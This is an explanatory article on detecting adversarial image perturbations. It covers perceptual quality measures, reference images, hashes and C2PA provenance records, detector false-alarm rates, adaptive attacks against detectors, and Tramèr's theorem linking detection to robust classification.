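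In one example, an FGSM image with a step of about 10 grey levels had a PSNR of 28.35 and an opinion score of 0.33. An image from the GUAP attack, which warped the picture in this case, had a PSNR of 27.36 and an opinion score of 0.58. The FGSM image was closer to the original by PSNR, but people found its noise more annoying. Warping can change many pixel values by moving edges slightly and still leave the picture looking natural.

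Liu and colleagues then trained their own measure, A2SM, to predict the opinion scores. It compares features that neural networks extract from both images, and gives more weight to areas where the perturbation is strong or the original contains something important. They tested it on photographs that were not in its training set:

| Measure | Linear correlation with opinion | Rank correlation with opinion |
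|---|---|---|
| A2SM | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| AHIQ, an older learned measure, retrained on the same data | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| PSNR | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| L2 distortion | 0.741 | 0.885 |
| L-infinity distortion | 0.292 | 0.657 |

PSNR did better than SSIM here, despite the example above. PSNR has the same rank correlation as L2 distortion because the images were all the same size, so the two measures rank them in the same order.

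Most of A2SM's advantage seems to come from its training data. AHIQ had a linear correlation of only 0.453 before retraining. When Liu and colleagues trained A2SM on a collection of ordinary distortions instead, its correlation was 0.873, about the same as PSNR's. A2SM is also vulnerable to attack. A further perturbation of about 1.3 grey levels, aimed at it, raised its scores by 0.09 to 0.20 on average.

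The opinion scores may be based on fewer ratings than the study's size suggests. The published rule for removing outliers discards any rating outside the 95% confidence interval of the mean. With 15 ratings, this interval extends about half a standard deviation either side of the mean, so the rule would discard about 60% of the ratings if they followed a bell curve.

Liu and colleagues deliberately took the viewpoint of an attacker, who has the clean image, so their study measures how visible a perturbation is beside the original, not how easy it is to detect without it. A slightly warped photograph may look wrong next to the original but ordinary on its own. Noise that nobody notices in five seconds may still be easy to detect by steganalysis.

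### When the original is not exact

Often the defender has only another copy of the original, which someone may have compressed, resized or cropped. If r is that copy, subtraction gives:

x' − r = δ + (x − r)

The second term contains every harmless difference between the copy and the true original. Suppose compression has changed the copy's pixels by amounts with a standard deviation of 3 grey levels. The difference between the copy and a clean image then has a variance of 9, and a perturbation of plus or minus 1 raises this to 10. That 11% increase is easier to detect than the 4% increase without a reference, but the defender again needs to know what variance to expect.

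If someone compressed the suspect image and the defender has the exact original, the defender may be able to get around this by compressing the original with the same software and settings, then comparing the results. The comparison will not isolate the perturbation, though, because the perturbation also changes the compression artefacts. *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis* (2025) models an edited and recompressed picture as the original plus the edit, with new artefacts that depend on both. The paper uses traces of compression to work out which of two related images came first. Subtraction cannot show the order, because swapping the images only reverses the signs of the differences.

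The defender also has to align the images if one has been cropped or resized. If a row of pixels alternates between 100 and 110, shifting it by one pixel changes every value by 10. The PSNR is then 28.1 decibels, close to that of the noisy FGSM image, although the picture looks the same.

Black, Bui and colleagues (2022) built *SImProv*, a system that finds the original of a suspect image in a trusted database, aligns the two and maps any edits. They trained it on pictures edited in Photoshop, and to ignore noise, recompression and resizing. The overlap between its maps and the true edited areas, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 0.57, compared with 0.23 for a map of pixel differences between the aligned images.

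That tolerance would probably make SImProv miss most adversarial perturbations, because a faint perturbation resembles the noise that the system was trained to ignore. Black and colleagues did not test it on any. SImProv's maps are also coarse, at only 7 by 7 cells.

A second photograph of the same scene is even less suitable for subtraction, because the noise, lighting and viewpoint will differ, and each can change pixels by more than a typical perturbation does. It is more useful for checking a picture's content. *EviScene* (2026), for example, instructs a fact-checking agent to distinguish copies of one photograph from separate photographs, and to treat compression and resizing as harmless unless they clearly alter factual content. A defender could also run the model on both photographs. If the model labels one "panda" and the other "dog", the suspect image should be examined more closely,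 though the change of viewpoint might also explain the difference.

### Hashes

A defender without the original may still have a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short code, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different code. If the owner published the hash before any attack, anyone can check whether a file has changed without seeing the original.

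Comparison with a clean original works well for training data. *Trainwreck* (2023) presents an attack that perturbs training images to damage the resulting classifier, and recommends comparing the images' hashes with those of a trusted copy as a reliable defence. It warns against older hashes such as MD5, because an attacker may be able to add data to a changed file so that its hash matches the original's.

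A hash mismatch doesn't show where a file changed, by how much or why. Harmless mismatches are common, since re-encoding, cropping, resizing and editing a caption stored in the file all change the hash. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined a collection of 3.3 million captioned web images first downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Discarding the other 1.8 million would protect against substituted images but also remove most of the collection.

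Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes because they give similar pictures similar codes. A defender can therefore use one to search for the original and, if the search succeeds, compare the images directly. The search depends heavily on the quality of the hash. In a test by Black and colleagues with 2 million images, the classical perceptual hash pHash ranked the right original first for 37% of images with only harmless changes and 17% of images that had also been edited. SImProv did so for 97% and 91%, respectively.

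A perceptual match does not show that the suspect image is clean, since a small perturbation normally leaves the hash almost unchanged. An attacker can also perturb an image to prevent a match, so that the defender never finds the original. Sun and colleagues tested eight perceptual hashes based on neural networks. Attackers with full knowledge of the system succeeded 98.6% of the time on average, and the DualShield defence reduced this to 11.8%. For attackers without access to the hash's inner workings, it reduced the success rate from 20.6% to 1.3%.

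### Signed provenance records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording a file's history. A camera or editing program attaches a record that can include where the image came from, what edits followed and a cryptographic hash of the content. It signs the record with a private key. Software can later check whether the image or the record has changed since it was signed, and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

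A valid record does not replace the original. It can list earlier images used to make the current one, but it usually doesn't contain their pixel data, so the defender has nothing to subtract. The history may also be incomplete. If someone crops a picture with a program that doesn't support the standard, the record may not mention the crop, even though the next program to sign the picture implicitly attests to it. A small perturbation could presumably go unrecorded in the same way.

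Many images also lose their records. An older draft of C2PA's guidance notes that social media platforms routinely remove the information attached to images, and that resizing or recompressing an image changes its data. The standard therefore allows an invisible watermark or a perceptual fingerprint to link an image to a record stored elsewhere. Because these links still work after small changes to the image, recovering a record this way does not show that the pixels are intact.

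C2PA also says that its records do not show whether the information in them is true. A signature protects whatever image the signer supplies, so an image perturbed before signing can have a valid record. A flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera let it sign a picture it had not taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Adam Horshack converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's file format, then used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to obtain a valid signature for it. The signed picture was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen, so the same method might have preserved an adversarial perturbation too. Nikon suspended the signing service and confirmed that it would revoke every certificate issued until then, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after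 major vulnerability exposed*.

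## What a positive or negative result establishes

Most images arrive without an original, a hash or a signed record, so the defender has to rely on a detector's result alone. The probability that a flagged image has been perturbed depends on the detector's error rates and on how common perturbed images are.

### How often an alarm is right

Consider a detector that catches 93.5% of perturbed images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, which is about as good as SRNet was against ordinary attacks. A service runs it on a million uploads, and one upload in a thousand carries a perturbation:

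| | Perturbed | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 935 | 49,950 | 50,885 |
| Passed | 65 | 949,050 | 949,115 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 935 of the 50,885 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct, because clean images are so common that the 5% that are wrongly flagged far outnumber all the perturbed ones. A flagged image is still 18 times as likely to carry a perturbation as a random upload.

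If one upload in ten were perturbed, 68% of the alarms would be correct. With equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, as in many experiments, the figure would be 95%. If perturbed images are much rarer in practice, almost all of a detector's alarms can be false even if its results in a paper look excellent.

A busy service needs a much lower false-positive rate. The next table assumes that the detector still catches 93.5% of perturbed images:

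| False-positive rate | False alarms per million uploads | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a service with ten million uploads a day would get about 1,000 false alarms daily. Assuming the same detection rate at that threshold is also generous, since a stricter threshold normally misses more attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a detector against attackers who knew how it worked. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 39% of PGD images at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 22% at 1%.

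Most experiments are too small to measure such low rates. Bonnet and colleagues tested on 1,000 photographs, and a rate of 0.01% would produce a false alarm in only about one such test in ten. As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms on n clean images, its true rate is probably below 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean images.

Setting the threshold also takes many images. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, describe a standard rule for choosing it. The defender scores n clean images and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a false-positive rate of α, the threshold is the score at this position, rounded up:

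position = (n + 1) × (1 − α)

With 999 clean images and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th score in ascending order. If a new clean image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 gaps before, between and after the sorted scores. Fifty of those gaps lie above the threshold, so the new image has a 5% chance of scoring above it. A target of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 clean images, because with fewer the threshold's position would be past the end of the list.

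The guaranteed rate is an average over many possible sets of calibration images, so the rate for a single set can differ from it. When Yun and colleagues used 5,000 images to set a threshold meant to flag 5%, their detector flagged 5.6% of another 5,000. Their detector computes its score from a network's activations, but the rule for setting the threshold works for any score.

### Innocent causes of irregular pixels

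The rule fails if the new images come from a different source. Yun and colleagues found that their detector could flag too many clean images after severe but harmless changes in the data. Resetting the threshold with clean images of the new kind brought the false-positive rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4% in all five cases they tried. This would be hard for a service that accepts uploads from anyone, because it receives many kinds of image at once.

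Ordinary editing can leave the same traces as an attack. For example, a row of pixels might alternate between 100 and 102, with a local average of 101. A sharpening filter that doubles each pixel's difference from the average turns the row into 99, 103, 99, 103. An attacker who lowers each 100 and raises each 102 by one grey level produces an identical row, so no detector can tell the two apart.

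Several other common causes can produce irregular statistics:

- Sensor noise and film grain add fine detail that is largely independent from pixel to pixel. Aldahdooh and colleagues blamed noise in clean images for the 22% false-positive rate of the natural-image-statistics detector on Tiny-ImageNet.
- JPEG compression removes some fine detail and adds artefacts at the edges of its blocks.
- Resizing changes how closely neighbouring pixels resemble one another.
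- Invisible watermarks are small, deliberate changes, often spread over the whole picture.

Bonnet and colleagues cite earlier work in which steganalysis methods such as SRM detected blurring, splicing (pasting in part of another picture) and gamma correction, which adjusts the brightness of the midtones. This range is useful for checking whether a photograph has been edited, but it makes an alarm harder to interpret, because an ordinary edit may have caused it. Few of the studies of adversarial images measured how often each kind of edit triggers a false alarm.

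### Perturbations that artists add themselves

Even a correct positive result does not show that anyone meant harm. Artists apply two similar tools, Glaze and Nightshade, to their own pictures before publishing them. Glaze protects their style from mimicry. Nightshade is designed to make an image generator that trains on the picture associate the artist's style with unrelated concepts. By June 2025, people had downloaded the tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

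Both tools make small changes intended to cause a model to produce an unwanted result, so their output fits the definition of an adversarial image. A company collecting training data may regard a Nightshade image as an attack, but the artist is using it to defend against unauthorised use. On a site for digital art, this kind of protection may well be the most likely cause of an alarm.

Perturbations from known tools can be very easy to detect. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a system that caught 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones. The researchers developed it to expose weaknesses in the protection that artists rely on. They could generate as many perturbed images as they needed because the tools are public. Artists also cannot change pictures already online to evade a later detector.

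LightShed's results are therefore strong evidence about Nightshade, but much weaker evidence about perturbations from an unknown source. The true-positive rate implies a test on at least 4,000 protected images. If the test included as many clean images, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.07%, even though no false alarms occurred. At that rate, if one image in a thousand were protected, nearly half of the alarms would be false.

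### What a negative result rules out

In the example of a million uploads, the detector passed 949,115 images, including 65 perturbed ones. A pass lowers the chance of a perturbation from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 14,600. This figure applies only to attacks that the detector catches 93.5% of the time. If an attacker used a steganographic method that reduced the detection rate to 21%, as one did for SRNet, a pass would lower the chance only to about 1 in 1,200.

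A negative result rules out only perturbations that would have changed what the detector measures. Smooth adversarial examples change local contrast very little, and several other kinds of attack fall outside many tests:

- An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, such as a sticker, that covers part of the picture. If it covers 2% of the image and doubles the variation there, the average variation over a uniform image rises by only 2%.
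- A change of colour balance shifts neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, so the differences between them stay nearly the same.
- A change of content, such as an added object or a misleading caption inside the picture, can consist entirely of ordinary-looking pixels.

A negative result also does not show that the model's answer is right, since models misread clean images too.

### Attackers who know the detector

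Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. Some attackers know only the model they want to fool. Others also know what kind of detector protects it and can build an approximate copy. Attackers with perfect knowledge have the detector's design, training data and output. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that an attacker could defeat all ten detectors they re-examined by changing the loss function used to generate the perturbations.

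That goal typically has this form:

goal = model's error − λ × detector's score

The attacker adjusts the pixels to make the goal as large as possible. The weight λ sets how much effort goes into evading the detector. *TriScore* (2026) presents a detector of unusual inputs and shows how much the choice of λ matters. The table gives the share of images that were both misclassified and undetected at a false-positive rate of 5%, for four classifiers:

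| Classifier | λ = 0 (detector ignored) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

With the best weight for each classifier, the attack succeeded on 86.5% to 99.3% of images. With a weight of λ = 4, it succeeded on fewer than a quarter, presumably because evading the detector left too little of the perturbation to fool the classifier. A researcher who had tried only that weight could have concluded that the detector resisted adaptive attacks.

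Training a detector against adaptive attackers helps, but not enough. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector is a second network, called a verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained to recover the correct label from images designed to fool both networks. An image counts as suspicious if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label.

Attackers who knew about the verifier could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the verifier detected about 39% of their images on CIFAR-10 and 47% on STL-10, which has larger images. Of the three attack methods, it had trained only on PGD, but it detected about as many images from the other two.

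The detector did much worse on CIFAR-10 against a Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 3, which allows typical changes of about 14 grey levels per pixel value. It caught only 2.7% of these images, less than the share of clean images it flagged. Someone who looked only at the AUC of 0.645 might have expected the detector to be of some use.

### Tramèr's theorem

Poor design may not be the only reason for these failures. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a sufficiently robust detector could be converted into a robust classifier, although a very slow one.

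The theorem concerns a system that either labels an image or rejects it. It starts from two premises about a clean original x and a distance ε, such as an L-infinity distortion of 8 grey levels:

1. The system gives x the correct label and does not reject it.
2. For every image within distance ε of x, the system either gives the correct label or rejects the image.

The conclusion is that someone could use this system to build a classifier that correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x, without rejecting any. The new classifier works as follows:

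1. It runs the original system on the suspect image x'. If the system gives a label, the classifier uses that label.
2. If the system rejects x', the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x' for one that the system does not reject, and uses the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because x lies within ε/2 of x' and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is within ε/2 of x', which is within ε/2 of x, so the image is within ε of x. By the second premise, the system either rejects this image or labels it correctly. The search stops only at an image that the system accepts, so the label must be correct.

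Error-correcting codes work in much the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets a mixture such as 010 and can tell there was an error. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearer of the two valid messages, which for 010 is 000. This works if only one bit flipped, but if two bits of 000 flipped, the receiver might get 011 and wrongly choose 111. The code can detect two errors but correct only one, just as the theorem turns detection at distance ε into classification at ε/2.

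### Checking published claims

The theorem lets researchers compare claims about detectors with the better-established results for classifiers. Tramèr considers a CIFAR-10 detector with a robust accuracy of 90% at 8 grey levels, meaning that for 90% of images, the system labels the clean version correctly and no perturbation within that limit can make it accept a wrong label. Such a detector would imply that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4 grey levels exists, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%.

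Most papers report error rates instead of robust accuracy, so Tramèr used a conservative conversion:

robust accuracy ≥ 100% − false-positive rate − share of attacks missed − classifier's error on clean images

One CIFAR-10 detector had a 20% false-positive rate and missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 limit of 4. Its classifier had a 5% error rate, so the claimed robust accuracy was at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of only 10% against attacks with an L2 limit of 2.

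He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. The table shows three that earlier sections describe:

| Detector | Distance claimed | Robust accuracy implied at half that distance | Best known classifier at half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 | at least 98% | 94% |
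| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues), ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8 grey levels | at least 66% | 79% |

Roth and colleagues' detector is one of the two that did not imply a breakthrough. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough, and Tramèr thinks it more likely that their attacks were too weak. Most of them did not test adaptive attacks. In one test on handwritten digits, the limit on the attacker's changes was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest one of another class. An attacker could therefore replace many digits with an unaltered image of a different digit, which no detector could reject without also rejecting clean images.

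Classifiers have improved since then, but the earlier claims would still be unusual. On RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, the leading CIFAR-10 model has 73.7% robust accuracy at 8 grey levels, compared with 66.1% for the best 2021 model trained without extra real images. A variant of the leading model scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists it as the most robust. RobustBench ranks it second because a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.1%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.6% for a network with a random element, but that result is not directly comparable because it comes from a different version of AutoAttack.

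By the theorem, these figures can be used to judge detectors at 16 grey levels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the leading model, predict in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that larger models and more data will raise robust accuracy at 8 grey levels to only about 90%. People also scored about 90% in a small experiment, because some perturbed images no longer looked like their original class. A detector with a robust accuracy of 95% at 16 grey levels would therefore imply a classifier that is more accurate at 8 grey levels than the people in that experiment.

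### The limits of the theorem

The theorem shows that robust detectors are about as hard to build as robust classifiers if computing time is ignored. It does not prove that robust detectors are impossible. The classifier in the proof is far too slow to run. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8 grey levels, it may have to search about 10^2,931 images, because each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine whole-number levels. A fast detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier did.

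Tramèr replies that the limit so far has been data, not computing power. Adversarial training already fits its CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, and the classifier in the proof needs no data beyond what the detector used. He would therefore be surprised if current methods needed only a slow search to achieve a breakthrough. Results with mathematical guarantees are consistent with this view. One classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4 grey levels, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8.

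The second premise covers every image within the limit, including the worst one an attacker could find. A detector that catches 99% of images from existing attacks does not satisfy this premise but may still be useful. The theorem also concerns a combined detector and classifier, which may accept a perturbed image as long as the label is correct. It does not directly limit how well a detector can perform the narrower task of detecting whether someone has changed the pixels.

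The theorem does not cover patches because its proof adds distances together, and the size of a patch does not behave like a distance. If images A and B differ by one small patch, and B and C differ by another, then A and C may differ in two opposite corners, which no single small patch can cover.

### Detectors as one layer of defence

Detectors can still stop attackers who do not account for them. Yun and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels and a false-positive rate of 5%. They counted only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. When an attacker searched for perturbations using only the classifier's outputs, the attack failed on 5.5% of images against the classifier alone and on 97.6% against the classifier and detector together. When the attacker knew the detector and optimised against it, the attack failed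 on between 21% and 23% of images against the two together.

Using a classifier hardened by adversarial training instead of the ordinary one raised resistance to the informed attacker to between 93.3% and 93.6%. Tramèr's test suggests this is plausible. If the hardened classifier got 85% of clean images right, for example, the combined robust accuracy would be at least 74%, below the 79% that classifiers had already reached at half the distance. But Yun and colleagues tried only three values of λ and acknowledge that stronger attacks might do better.

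*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) found that robust training of the classifier improved detection without any change to the detector. However, robust training lowers accuracy on clean images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's survey average 93.7% on these images, almost 6 percentage points below the best ordinary model.

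Requiring two detectors to agree could make alarms more reliable. Suppose each caught 93.5% of perturbed images and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, and their mistakes were unrelated. In the example of a million uploads, 26% of the alarms raised by both would be correct, compared with 1.8% for one detector alone. But their mistakes might be related, since a grainy photograph could trigger both. An attack can also defeat several detectors at once. The images optimised against TriScore evaded five standard detectors at least 99% of the time, although the attack wasn't designed for those five. Combining detectors therefore helps most when they rely on different evidence, such as pixel statistics, the stability of the model's answer and a search for the original.

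Blocking every flagged upload would mostly affect innocent users, but the detector in the example narrows a million images down to about 51,000, which makes slower checks practical. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) penalizes rejecting an image most when the perturbation is small, and the penalty may fall as the perturbation grows. This makes sense when many of the small changes have harmless causes. A service could then try to classify images correctly despite faint irregularities and reject only those with stronger ones.
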